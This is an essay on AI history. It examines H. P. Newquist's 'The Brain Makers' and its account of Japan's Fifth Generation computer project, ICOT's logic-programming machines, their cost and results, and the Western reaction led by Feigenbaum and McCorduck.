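# H. P. Newquist on Japan's Fifth Generation project and the Western response

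## H. P. Newquist and the story told in "The Brain Makers"

In October 1981 the Japanese government announced Fifth Generation Computer Systems (the Fifth Generation project), a ten-year research programme to build computers that reason. It ran from 1982 to 1992. During those years the United States and Britain also set up large computing programmes, which many writers have described as replies to Japan. The American business journalist H. P. (Harvey) Newquist told the episode as part of a longer story in *The Brain Makers* (1994), which covers artificial intelligence from its origins, through its first commercial boom in the 1980s, to the collapse that came after.

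Newquist covered AI as a business. From 1984 he edited and published a newsletter, AI Trends. He wrote columns for the trade weekly Computerworld and for two specialist magazines, AI Expert and Expert Systems Journal, and in 1987 he chaired two industry conferences. He says on his web page, HP Newquist's *Artificial Intelligence*, that he has written a million words or more on the subject. *The Brain Makers* followed ten years of this work. Sams Publishing of Indianapolis, part of Macmillan, published the 488-page book in 1994, and Relayer Books later reissued it.

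Newquist later curated a touring museum exhibition on AI. Before its premiere, he told the Orlando Science Center that every government in the world was developing the technology, which he described as "still math". His home page in 2026 lists his books, exhibitions and music, but has nothing on Japan or the present rivalry between countries over AI. The 1994 book is the best source for his view of the Fifth Generation project.

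### The boom he covered

The boom centred on the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, lists the usual parts: a store of facts, a set of rules, and a way for the user to enter the details of a case. One of her examples is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University wrote in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics. In a typical MYCIN rule, if the patient has meningitis and serious burns, the stained culture showed no organisms, and the infection may be bacterial, then there is some evidence for the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. With enough such rules, MYCIN recommended antibiotics about as accurately as a physician.

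Companies rushed to adopt expert systems once one had saved a business money. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large computer maker, used an expert system called R1, or XCON, to configure customers' orders for new machines. By 1986 it was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year, according to a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, quoted in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016). According to the same textbook, the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and another 500 in development.

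University researchers left to found firms. Some sold "shells", programs that could apply rules but needed the customer to supply the knowledge. Others sold Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers preferred. Symbolics was the biggest of the hardware firms. Large corporations bought stakes. In 1984 DEC paid $2 million for a tenth of Carnegie Group, which four Carnegie Mellon scientists had started the year before. Phillips gives the press much of the credit for the excitement, and later much of the blame. The executives did nothing to calm it, since it brought them customers and capital. Forecasts made in 1986 for the 1990 AI market ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, while actual revenues, on her figures, averaged around $400 million. She warns that reputable magazines printed very different numbers for the same year,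 so none of these totals deserves much weight.

Muehlhauser concludes that people were mostly excited about commercially useful programs for narrow jobs. Few experts in the early 1980s publicly forecast machines with human-level general intelligence, and he thinks the field had learned some caution from the failed predictions of the 1950s and 1960s.

Phillips gives several causes for the bust. Shells needed a great deal of customising before they were useful, and buyers' own computer departments could rarely do it alone, so the software firms became consultancies with thin profits. Programs written in Lisp did not connect easily to the databases where companies kept their information. Phillips says that very few of the expert systems built in the decade ever went into service, which is hard to reconcile with DuPont's hundred. Meanwhile, ordinary workstations, and then personal computers,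 became fast enough to run Lisp, so customers no longer had a reason to buy special machines. Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), the main rival of Symbolics, filed for bankruptcy in 1987, and Symbolics followed in 1993. Senior researchers had already used the term "AI winter" for such a slump on a conference panel in 1984, when they warned their colleagues that expectations had risen too high.

Japan announced the project early in the boom, in October 1981 according to Warren (1982), *A view of the fifth generation and its impact*. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched and paid for it, and the new Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo ran it. Three Western programmes usually count as the main replies. American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). DARPA, the US Defense Department's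 agency for advanced research, began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and the British government began the Alvey Programme at about the same time.

### What Newquist wrote about Japan and the West

The publisher sold *The Brain Makers* as a story about people. According to the jacket text on the book's web page, AI is "about power", including the power to use intelligent computers as a weapon in corporate competition and battles between egos, and "man is the real story". The same page advertises a "behind the scenes look" at government programmes such as the Fifth Generation project and at the founding of MCC. Japan was therefore part of a larger story about ambition and rivalry.

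In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Newquist writes that early AI scientists had to ask how a machine could think like a human if nobody knew how humans think (p. 69). "At first this seemed like a minor problem," he writes, and most of them expected to get past it in a matter of years. Muehlhauser also counts Newquist among the historians who believe that Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who attacked AI in the 1960s, was right on many points. Given these views, Newquist was unlikely to be gentle with a government plan for reasoning machines.

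Phillips used the book as a main source and cites pages 151 to 153 for the start of the Japanese story. In her account, Japan held a meeting in 1979 to plan its high technology for the coming decade, and this led to the joint project of industry, universities and government. Britain "responded with the Alvey Project", and in the United States AI researchers set up research centres inside large corporations and started companies. The wording is hers, but the order presumably follows Newquist's pages, and it presents Britain's programme as a direct answer to Japan. The American start-ups are harder to read as a response, because Symbolics and LMI both date from 1980, before Japan announced its project.

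A fuller outline of the book survives in an old internet discussion. In April 1994 Nagle (1994), in *"The Brain Makers", by HP Newquist*, recommended it on the Usenet message boards as an exposé in which Newquist mentions all the major players and mostly trashes them. Six days later another reader, Jorn Barger, replied with a long chronology. Barger called it "a synopsis of the book, in the form of a timeline", so he compiled it from Newquist, though the phrasing and the choice of events may be his own. His entry for 1992 does use Newquist's word "whimper" when it has the Fifth Generation project ending "with a whimper".

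On Japan and the West, Barger's entries run as follows:

| Year | Event in Barger's synopsis |
|---|---|
| 1981 | Kazuhiro Fuchi announces the Fifth Generation project |
| 1983 | A book on the project by Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, "sounds alarm"; Feigenbaum appears on Merv Griffin's television talk show |
| 1983 | American companies form MCC under Bobby Ray Inman |
| 1983 | DARPA commits $600 million over five years to Strategic Computing |
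| 1984 | The European Community starts its ESPRIT research programme |
| 1984 | Doug Lenat begins the CYC project at MCC |
| 1992 | The Fifth Generation project ends; its successor, Real World Computing, begins "with big money" |

Barger gives dates but no causes. His entries for MCC and DARPA don't mention Japan, and only the phrase about Feigenbaum raising the alarm suggests that one event led to another. He also leaves out Alvey, which Phillips found in the book, so his list is incomplete on this subject. The chronology is good evidence that Newquist covered these events and treated Feigenbaum's book as a turning point, but weak evidence that he thought fear of Japan led to the American funding.

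The list does indicate how much attention each subject gets. Fewer than ten of its roughly ninety entries concern Japan or the public programmes and consortia of the early 1980s. Most of the rest are about how companies fared, especially Symbolics. Barger remarked that, given its emphasis, the book could have been titled "The Great LISP-Machine Bubble".

In his best-known sentence on Japan, Newquist wrote that on June 1, 1992, the project "ended not with a successful roar, but with a whimper", a play on the ending of T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men". Later accounts of the AI winter cite pages 431 to 434 of the book for the reason behind the disappointment, which was that expectations had far exceeded what anyone could build.

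Hwang (황, 1992) confirms the date in *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過*, a South Korean research note on the project's merits and faults. Hwang reports that an international conference on the Fifth Generation opened in Japan on June 1, and that the Japanese government used it to close the ten years of research and make all the results public. Hwang also says that a committee had met twelve days earlier to set up the Real World Computing project, which fits Barger's last entry. The trade press reached much the same verdict at the time. Tech Monitor reported that MITI ended the project and admitted that it had missed its goal of computers that solve problems by inference as people do.

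### Moravec's review, and how far to trust the book

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed *The Brain Makers* in *The Great 1980s AI Bubble*, published in AI Magazine (Moravec, 1994). He found its descriptions of people, places and events good, "if glib", but its technical explanations "poor to inane". He wrote that it took him a quarter of the book to recognise "a journalist with an attitude". In Moravec's reading, Newquist sneers at academics at every opportunity, calling them variations on "geek", and fawns on executives from the best business schools. The book contains more sneering than fawning because researchers founded most of the early AI companies.

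Moravec's complaint about coverage matters more than his complaint about tone. Newquist covers Stanford through the companies that Feigenbaum founded, so he barely mentions John McCarthy's AI laboratory there, which helped set off a boom in industrial robots five years before the AI boom. He dismisses Allen Newell's research on reasoning programs at Carnegie Mellon, which Moravec calls world-leading but which nobody was marketing. He also passes over Mathematica, a successful mathematics program for technical users. Moravec wrote that research labs, engineering offices and factory floors "are simply not on Harvey Newquist's beat". He still found the book "pretty interesting" within its "one-sided scope".

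Moravec was not a neutral critic, since he was an academic researcher at the university where Newell had his laboratory. Other readers were kinder. Barger found the book "totally readable and engaging", and when someone on Usenet asked whether Newquist had ignored Newell and his collaborator Herbert Simon, Barger said no, although Moravec's charge was that Newquist had dismissed Newell's work, not ignored it. Phillips, who was writing about the companies, admired the book's thoroughness but saw a related weakness, writing that Newquist "does not analyze too deeply the reasons it happened as it did". She had interviewed him and drew heavily on his data, so she had no obvious motive to criticize him unfairly.

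These criticisms apply more strongly to the Japanese chapters than to the rest of the book. Newquist was strongest on companies, money, personalities and the mood of the industry, and he is probably a good source on those subjects, including how American executives talked about Japan. MCC, a consortium that companies formed and paid for, was close to his usual subjects, but ICOT was a government-funded research institute with nothing to sell. Judging its work meant judging new programming languages and experimental parallel machines, the kind of technical matter that Moravec thought Newquist handled worst.

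Newquist's verdict also depends on how success is measured. Tech Monitor criticized the project because most of the participating companies had built only one-off prototypes and never put them into production. To a business reporter that is close to a definition of failure, but for a research programme it may be an ordinary result. Newquist and the trade press were both inclined to judge the project by its products, so their agreement is weaker support for his verdict than it looks. Moravec, who shared few of Newquist's sympathies, was also dismissive, and put the project on his list of ventures that "evaporated with the 1980s", next to Symbolics and Teknowledge. But he gave it half a sentence and no technical assessment, so his agreement does not settle much either. Whether "whimper" is fair depends on what MITI and ICOT had promised in 1981 and on what their researchers had working by 1992.

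## What the Fifth Generation project promised and what it produced

Engineers of the 1970s sorted computers into generations by their parts. The first generation used vacuum tubes, the second transistors, the third integrated circuits, and the fourth, then just arriving, chips that each held a very large number of components. MITI's planners wanted the fifth generation to differ in how it worked. Earlier computers followed the design that John von Neumann described in the 1940s, in which one processor carries out instructions in order. The new machines would use many processors working together to draw conclusions from a store of knowledge.

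MITI asked JIPDEC, a Japanese computing institute, for a first study in the mid-1970s. From 1979 to 1981, a committee from universities, government laboratories and industry met well over a hundred times to work out the details. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reprints much of a later history of the project by Koichi Furukawa, a deputy director of ICOT. According to Furukawa, Japanese computers had caught up with the best foreign ones, and officials were debating whether national projects should now take the risks of original research. The committee chose logic programming for writing the software and parallel machines for running it fast.

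### How a logic program works

In an ordinary program, the programmer writes out the steps. In a logic program the programmer writes down what is true, and the computer finds the steps. Take two facts and a rule:

- Taro is a parent of Hanako.
- Hanako is a parent of Ken.
- X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y, and Y is a parent of Z.

In Prolog, the logic programming language that ICOT started with, the rule reads `grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z)`. Suppose a user asks who Taro's grandchild is. The computer searches for a fact or rule whose conclusion fits the question. Only the rule fits, with Taro in the place of X, so the computer replaces the question with two smaller ones: who is Taro's child, and who is that person's child? The first fact gives Hanako as Taro's child, and the second gives Ken as Hanako's. The computer can therefore answer that Ken is Taro's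 grandchild, although the programmer never wrote that down.

The computer makes one logical inference each time it resolves a question by matching it to a fact or a rule. This answer took three. The committee aimed for a prototype with a thousand processors that would make 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). At the lower rate, a machine could in principle answer about 33 million such questions per second. ICOT's single-processor PSI-II made about 300,000 inferences per second in 1988, according to William Dally, an MIT computer architect who visited ICOT that year and wrote about it in a bulletin of ONR Far East (1989), the US Navy's scientific liaison office in the region.

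The example also shows why parallel machines are hard to program. If two processors each take one of the smaller questions, the second can't start until the first has found Hanako. Prolog had no good way to express this kind of waiting, which Furukawa calls a serious problem for the project. Kazunori Ueda solved it with a new language, Guarded Horn Clauses, which drew on earlier work by Keith Clark, Steve Gregory and Ehud Shapiro. In Ueda's language, the computer holds a question until the values it needs are available. It also commits to one suitable rule, whereas Prolog keeps the alternatives and goes back to them if the first attempt fails. A program that can't go back may miss answers that pure logic allows. ICOT developed Guarded Horn Clauses into its main language, KL1, and designed its parallel machines and their software around it.

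### Who ran it and what it cost

MITI and the computer companies set up ICOT in 1982, with Kazuhiro Fuchi in charge of research. Manufacturers such as Fujitsu and NEC sent researchers to ICOT, usually for three years at a time, and helped to build the machines. MITI paid for the research in stages, and the last stage grew from three years to four:

| Fiscal years | Purpose | Budget (billion yen) |
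|---|---|---|
| 1982–84 | Basic technologies | 8 |
| 1985–88 | Small and medium-sized subsystems | 22 |
| 1989–91 | Complete prototype | 21 |
| 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | 3.6 |

The project formally closed in March 1993, at the end of fiscal 1992, some months after the June 1992 conference that Newquist took as the end. David Warren, a British computer scientist who had followed the project from the start, thought the timetable did harm. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, he argues that nobody can plan ten years of basic research in advance, and that fixed phases and hardware deadlines kept ICOT from changing direction.

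Published figures for the project's cost differ widely. According to some histories, Japan set aside about $850 million in 1981. The New York Times put the spending at $400 million in a report of June 5, 1992, which Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The second figure is sound, because *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million, which agrees with Furukawa's figures for the stages. That conversion implies a rate of 130 yen to the dollar. At the 1982 rate of roughly 250 yen, the same sum would have been about $217 million.

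For 54 billion yen to equal $850 million, the exchange rate would have to be about 64 yen to the dollar, which it never was in this period. MITI also had no ten-year sum to set aside, because it negotiated the budget with the Ministry of Finance every year. The $850 million figure is probably an early forecast that assumed large contributions from the companies. The companies did contribute more than staff. Dally had the impression that they donated much of the cost of components and tooling. The full cost was therefore somewhat above 54 billion yen, but nothing suggests that it was double.

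### Machines that converse and translate

The project can be judged by its public image, by ICOT's technical plan and by commercial use. The public image was of machines that would talk with their users and translate between languages. In his speech to the 1992 conference, Fuchi said people had believed that ICOT meant to solve some of the hardest problems in AI within ten years, or to build a machine that translated as well as a human. He traced this belief to the conference of October 1981, where speakers had discussed their dreams, which newspapers then reported as sensational news.

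Fuchi said the plans were much more modest by the time the project started. The planners had dropped machine translation, partly because Japanese companies were already developing simple translators. They had also cut most of the work on pattern recognition, to which MITI had already devoted a separate ten-year project.

This account is convenient for Fuchi, but other people close to the project largely confirm it. Wolfgang Bibel, a German logician who lectured at the 1981 conference, recalls in his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel 1992) that the first report included a vision of knowledge engineering "for political reasons", and that the public mistook it for the final targets. Warren calls the original plan "rather broad and fuzzy" and says its announcement generated a lot of hype. So the Japanese planners did publish the vision, even if they never intended to build all of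 it.

By this standard Newquist was right to call the ending a whimper. ICOT's researchers wrote experimental programs that handled language, including one called DUALS, but nobody there built a machine that could hold a conversation. Newquist blames inflated expectations, which is close to Fuchi's own explanation.

### ICOT's technical plan

ICOT did much better against its own targets. Its engineers built parallel inference machines (PIMs) to several designs. Tärnlund's *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* puts their speed at about 100 million LIPS, while Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe's *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993) gives 150 million. Both figures are near the bottom of the planned range.

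Furukawa's projections imply that a single PIM processor made roughly 200,000 inferences per second, fewer than the PSI-II made in 1988. The gain in speed therefore came from running many processors at once, as was expected when the project bet on parallel machines.

ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* counts about 1,000 processors "in total", which seems to combine several machines, so there may never have been a single prototype of the planned size. Tärnlund also warns that these LIPS "may not quite be the original LIPS". An inference in KL1 is probably less work than one in Prolog, because the computer does not have to remember the alternatives.

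The software was at least as impressive as the hardware. ICOT's programmers wrote an operating system, PIMOS, in about 133,000 lines of KL1. Many computer scientists had thought logic programming unsuitable for operating systems, which have to track a constantly changing state. ICOT's programmers also wrote a database system, a theorem prover, and programs for legal reasoning, chip design and protein sequence analysis. ICOT reported that on some problems the parallel versions ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor.

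Most of the praise comes from people with a stake in logic programming. In June 1992 ICOT invited foreign experts to evaluate the project at a workshop, and one of them, Shapiro (1992), compared the workshop to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials in the room. Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another, praised the project and urged MITI to keep ICOT running. Shapiro belonged to this group himself, since his language was a forerunner of KL1. Bibel had shared Fuchi's vision since 1979 and told readers that they might consider him biased. Warren had designed an instruction set that the PSI machines closely resembled.

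The friendly reviewers also had criticisms. Shapiro concluded that ICOT had reached its technological goals, but that its applications showed only that the approach was practical, whereas supporters had hoped to prove it superior beyond doubt. He thought that ICOT's researchers had developed the applications in an artificial setting, and that people who needed such programs should have written them.

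Dally was harsher. He admired the machines' scale and competent engineering but found few new ideas in them. He thought the commitment to a logic language had pushed ICOT into narrow solutions that would not help anyone building another kind of parallel computer. Dally worked on a different approach to parallel computing and visited before the PIMs were finished, so he isn't a perfect judge either. Still, his criticism is compatible with the later results, because a team can meet a speed target through solid engineering without making progress on the general problems of parallel computing.

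ICOT promised fast parallel inference and delivered it, so "whimper" is the wrong word for the technical results. But ICOT had chosen its own measure of success, logical inferences per second (LIPS), and few people outside logic programming cared about it.

### Commercial use

Even the project's supporters agree that it had almost no commercial effect. Bibel wrote that an economist would have to call it "a total failure", because its economic impact by 1992 was probably close to zero. Feigenbaum and Shrobe report that the applications never got beyond demonstrations, and that the computer makers grew disenchanted because the project offered their customers little and relied on a language outside the mainstream. The New York Times blamed a shift in the industry, which left an approach that seemed wise in 1982 at odds with the market ten years later.

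Specialised hardware was part of the project's trouble, as it was for the makers of Lisp machines. Bibel conceded that by the time engineers finish a specialised machine, general-purpose computers may have improved enough to cancel its advantage. He still expected specialised machines to win in the end.

In June 1992 MITI offered ICOT's software, with its source code, free to anyone, including foreigners. Few people could use it, because the large KL1 programs needed ICOT's own machines. A version of KL1 for ordinary Unix computers existed, but Furukawa says it was good only for learning the language. MITI therefore funded a two-year follow-on project to move KL1 and PIMOS to standard machines. That project ran until March 1995, which is why some writers date the end of the whole effort to 1995.

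Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that commercial results were never the goal and that the government was paying for basic research to benefit the international community. Fuchi had already made a similar point in 1984, when he told Creative Computing that companies could look after short-term benefits themselves. But "never" is too strong, because in the same interview Fuchi expected the real impact to be on personal computers, and Shapiro recalls that supporters hoped commercial applications would be well on their way within ten years. Newquist's verdict holds for the market, although Fuchi had not promised products by 1992.

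Companies did get trained people. The New York Times credited the project with training "hundreds, perhaps thousands" of engineers. ICOT had around 100 researchers at a time, on three-year assignments, so no more than a few hundred can have worked there. A figure in the thousands must include people in the companies' own laboratories. Tärnlund expected significant benefits once the researchers returned to their companies, but nobody seems to have measured those benefits.

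MITI's side made no great claims for the project either. Yuji Yamadori, a director at JIPDEC, wrote in 1993 that the project had met its objectives "to a certain extent".

### Unger's explanation

J. Marshall Unger, a linguist then at the University of Hawaii, thought all these discussions missed the project's real purpose. He argues in *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* (1987) that Japan wanted reasoning machines because ordinary computers could not cope with Japanese writing. The script mixes thousands of Chinese characters, called kanji, with two sets of phonetic signs. Most kanji have several readings, and many different words sound alike, so even filing and indexing are laborious.

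Getting text into a computer was the worst bottleneck. Users could write characters by hand for the machine to recognise, but this worked badly. Typists could memorise a code for each character, or type the sounds and then pick the right kanji from a list the computer proposed. In chapter 3 of *The Fifth Generation Fallacy*, Unger points out that Japan could have avoided the problem at almost no cost by using roman letters wherever kanji were not essential. He believed that Japanese schools had taught people to regard kanji as indispensable, so the government turned to artificial intelligence instead. He wrote that the project was "guaranteed to fail" as an attack on the kanji problem.

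William Hannas, who reviewed the book, found Unger's thesis highly original and agreed with much of what he wrote about computers. But Hannas (1988), in *Reviews (I)*, notes that the project's leaders never stated this goal. Unger inferred it from their remarks and priorities. Hannas considered most of the difficulties with kanji large and expensive inconveniences, which are not reason enough to reinvent the computer.

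The project's priorities fit Unger's theory badly. A government that wanted machines to read and write Japanese would hardly have cut most of the pattern recognition research from the plan, and a target in inferences per second has little to do with choosing the right character. Shapiro gave a simpler motive in a report on his 1982 visit, writing that the project was meant to raise Japan's prestige and refute the charge that Japan only exploited knowledge from abroad. Unger was right to expect limited results from the project, but handling kanji did not require a fifth generation of computers. Japanese users today type the sounds and pick from the characters that an ordinary phone or computer suggests.

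## The alarm in the West and those who disputed it

The West became alarmed years before ICOT had any results to judge. MITI presented its plan at a conference in Tokyo on October 19–22, 1981, and invited foreign computer scientists to hear it. The proceedings, *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*, and the keynote, "Challenge for Knowledge Information Processing Systems", both carry the name of Tohru Moto-oka of Tokyo University. He presumably meant a technical challenge, but by 1983 American writers were describing Japan's project as a challenge to the United States.

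Americans who heard about the plan disagreed about it from the start. In *Blast from the past*, rbielak reprints a Daily News article from April 1983 that describes the debate. Richard Dolen of the US Office of Naval Research, who had attended the meeting, and Edward Feigenbaum thought the project was the clearest and most urgent challenge yet to American dominance in computing. Jacob Schwartz, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the Japanese goals were unrealistic. He expected artificial intelligence to arrive "over the next couple of centuries".

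Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, explains that the announcement came as a shock because AI had little standing in the West, and Japan, an unexpected source, had suddenly put it at the centre of a national programme. People took the plan seriously because Japan had already beaten Western firms in cars and semiconductors. Schlossstein (1983), in *Fifth Generation (Book Review)* for the Dallas Morning News, reports that Japan made more cars and steel than any other country, and over half the world's television sets. It had almost no competition in video recorders and dominated the market for 64K memory chips. Schlossstein also wrongly claims that Japan led the way in AI, when American researchers had pioneered most of the field.

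That mistake points to a weakness in the comparison. Engineers already understood cars, televisions and memory chips when Japanese firms learned to make them better. Success with those products was good evidence that Japan could build fast parallel machines, but not that it could make a machine understand speech.

Much of the press coverage also lumped ICOT's project together with a separate Japanese supercomputer project as "the fifth generation". *Introduction to the fifth generation*, an article in Communications of the ACM, points out that MITI was running national projects in supercomputing and robotics at the same time. The supercomputer project aimed at 10 billion arithmetic operations per second, and its machines would compete directly with those of American makers such as Cray. ICOT's machines would not, since the only comparable products, according to Gaines, were Lisp machines,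 which had a small specialist market. BusinessWeek's *The Battle of the Supercomputers* (1983) reported that Hitachi and Fujitsu would deliver machines faster than America's by 1984 and planned to lead the industry by 1990. This was a much nearer threat to American sales than anything at ICOT, so readers who confused the two projects would have thought the Fifth Generation far more urgent than it was.

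### The argument of "The Fifth Generation"

Feigenbaum wrote *The Fifth Generation* (1983) with Pamela McCorduck, a science writer who had already published a history of AI. Fehling (1983), the book review editor of AI Magazine, called it a best seller, "at least around Palo Alto", the town next to Stanford. It reached well beyond Palo Alto, and the Christian Science Monitor's *The great race* repeated the book's description of 40 researchers and a flamboyant leader who would produce reasoning machines within ten years if the project stayed on schedule.

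Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984), in *The fifth generation*, a version adapted for the magazine Creative Computing, argue as follows:

1. Knowledge is replacing land, labour and capital as the main source of a nation's wealth.
2. Computers that reason, which will grow out of today's expert systems, are the way to exploit it.
3. Japan has a coordinated national plan to build and sell these computers.
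4. The United States, which pioneered the technology, has no plan.
5. The United States therefore needs a national effort, and should start at once.

The conclusion also depends on Feigenbaum and McCorduck's claim that the technology will turn a small advantage into a large and eventually decisive one. Otherwise, a country that started late could catch up, as Japan had done in cars.

Feigenbaum led one of the main groups that had developed expert systems and had co-founded two companies that sold AI software, so a national programme would probably have brought money to both his field and his firms. This interest is a good reason to check his claims about what expert systems could do, but it doesn't make them false. Dolen, a Navy official, was just as worried. Even Schwartz, who doubted the Japanese goals, agreed with Feigenbaum that American computer research was fragmented and that the dominant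 machines would probably be Japanese unless Americans got organised.

### Knowledge, and machines to exploit it

Feigenbaum and McCorduck supported their claim about wealth with the sociologist Daniel Bell's prediction of a "postindustrial" society organised around theoretical knowledge. They also noted that farming had employed nearly 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and now needed 3 percent, and that economists expected manufacturing to shrink in the same way. Most of the remaining workers would deal in services and information, so a machine that made them more productive would have enormous effects. The trend was real and shows that such a machine would be valuable, but it doesn't show that anyone could build one.

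Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the harshest review, which appeared in The New York Review of Books in October 1983. He accused Feigenbaum and McCorduck of confusing information with knowledge in their book. They had written that computers produce information, and that machines would take over from people in producing the world's future knowledge. Weizenbaum replied that computers only transform information, and usually lose some of it. A computer that adds 2 and 5 gets 7, but nobody can tell from the 7 which numbers it added. He was right about the arithmetic, but that doesn't refute the economic argument, because DEC's configuration program saved the company millions of dollars without creating any information in Weizenbaum's sense.

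Expert systems were a weaker point in the argument. Feigenbaum and McCorduck compared them to the hand-built cars of 1890 and expected Japan to mass-produce them as Henry Ford had mass-produced cars. But the slow part of building an expert system was collecting the knowledge. According to the Daily News article, a knowledge engineer needed about an hour of interviewing to get one usable rule from a human expert, and the United States had only 50 to 100 knowledge engineers. At that rate, one engineer would need half a year to build a system of 1,000 rules, before any corrections, and the whole country could have produced at most a couple of hundred such systems a year. Mass-producing the computers would not have made collecting the rules any faster. Feigenbaum proposed having the computer interview the expert, but he admitted that this would take many years, and according to the article it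 wasn't among Japan's goals.

John McCarthy, the Stanford AI pioneer, saw a deeper gap in the project's lack of work on common sense. His review (1984), which appeared in the magazine Reason and circulated on Usenet as *fifth generation*, separates the engineering from the science. He called parallel machines for logic programming "a straightforward engineering task" and had little doubt that ICOT would build them, as it later did. Common sense covers what everybody knows about ordinary things, which experts never think to mention in interviews. McCarthy thought that giving it to a computer would take scientific discoveries, which nobody can schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on the problem, the answer was "no-one". He doubted that it suited engineers on a three-year loan from computer companies.

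Weizenbaum made a similar forecast on different grounds. He expected some remarkable Japanese hardware, though nothing radically ahead of American designs. He thought the prospects for full success were "very dim" if words like "understanding" and "judgment" kept their usual meanings. His main evidence was that in 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had already announced machines that think, learn and create. A failed boast from 25 years earlier is a reason for caution, but it is weak evidence about a new plan. McCarthy's case was stronger because he named something specific the machines would need and had checked whether anyone at ICOT was working on it.

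### Japan's plan and America's lack of one

Feigenbaum and McCorduck estimated the Japanese government's share of the cost at about $450 million, and expected the companies to match it or perhaps double it. ICOT looked more modest when they visited in August 1982. Forty researchers sat at long tables in one room, with a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals connected to a larger machine. The hardware team had planned to build its first prototype in two years, which its members already thought reckless, and Kazuhiro Fuchi angrily told them to do it in eighteen months. Some of the researchers came from companies that expected the project to embarrass Japan internationally and had lent staff only under pressure from MITI. Within two months, these researchers had caused so much trouble that their colleagues asked Fuchi to deal with them.

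Feigenbaum and McCorduck told all this as a story about a daring leader. It also counts against their claim that Japan was acting as one, because some of the firms that were meant to turn the research into products did not believe in it. McCarthy noted that the project's 40 people were a tiny part of Japan's computer effort, although the project was due to grow.

The plan was also less definite than it looked from abroad. Warren was already discussing reactions to it in 1982. A decade later he recalled that people took some time to see past the grand objectives to Fuchi's actual idea, and he put the word "threat" in quotation marks when describing how foreigners saw the project.

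Gaines offered a more commercial explanation of Japan's motives. He argued that chip makers would soon be able to produce far more than professional users could buy, and that only consumers could buy the rest. Ordinary people would buy computers they could talk to, so research on speech, pictures and knowledge made business sense. Gaines inferred this from the economics of chips, and it fits only loosely with ICOT's emphasis on inference speed. But if he was right, Japan was trying to enlarge the market for computers, which is less alarming than a plan to control the world's knowledge.

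The claim that America had no plan was true in the narrow sense that no single programme directed its heavy spending on computer research. Weizenbaum estimated that DARPA had spent around $500 million on such research, more than MITI was expected to spend on the Fifth Generation, though over a longer period and on many more subjects. By August 1984, when Creative Computing printed the claim again, it was out of date even in that narrow sense, because MCC and DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative were both under way.

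### Whether to answer with a national effort

Reviewers differed about what Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted. Weizenbaum thought they were recommending a programme on the scale of the moon landings, and so did Birss, in *Computers that think in Japanese?*, a New Zealand newspaper review that called the book a polemic. McCarthy found them "properly cautious" about the form of an American project. In the magazine version they ask only that America act at once, with "whatever plan is chosen". The comparison with the moon landings was still in use in 1989, when the Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* applied it to the Japanese project itself and described that project as a "multibillion-dollar effort", a figure several times the real cost.

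McCarthy thought a programme like Apollo would be a disaster for AI. In his draft of the review, filed under his initials as JMC (1983), he argued that Apollo's planners could foresee the whole project, so they pushed whatever was in the plan and ruthlessly cut everything else, whereas in AI nobody could tell which research would matter. He wanted researchers to propose their own goals and funders to choose among the proposals. Under a single national plan, he warned, the group with the best political skills might win. He pointed out that modern integrated circuits descended from an approach that the government had refused to support in 1960. But he welcomed MCC, because companies were paying for it and it would add a new source of money for basic research.

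McCarthy too would have benefited from the system he preferred, since he worked on common-sense reasoning, a subject with no products to sell. His argument is still consistent with Warren's complaint about ICOT's fixed timetable.

He also attacked the assumption that computing was a contest with one survivor. He wrote that Western computer scientists were using the project to spur on their colleagues and governments, in "apocalyptic language" that suggested "a battle to the death". In the notes at the end of his draft, he said more bluntly that journalists hold a reader's attention by threatening him with death if he stops reading. Margaret Boden, a British specialist in the philosophy of AI, gave another reason for calm in *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (1983). She observed that researchers in several countries were already working on the main problems, and that progress did not depend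 on Japan's success. If so, Japan could hardly keep the results to itself. Feigenbaum and McCorduck complained, in a passage that Weizenbaum quotes, that Japan had a "casual attitude toward secrecy" about technology. Their worry was military, but the lack of secrecy would also have made it easier for American companies to catch up.

Schlossstein reports that those raising the alarm had a fallback argument, that the project would produce enormous spin-offs even if it failed. This made the alarm very hard to disprove. The same argument supports almost any large research programme, so it gives no particular reason to copy Japan's.

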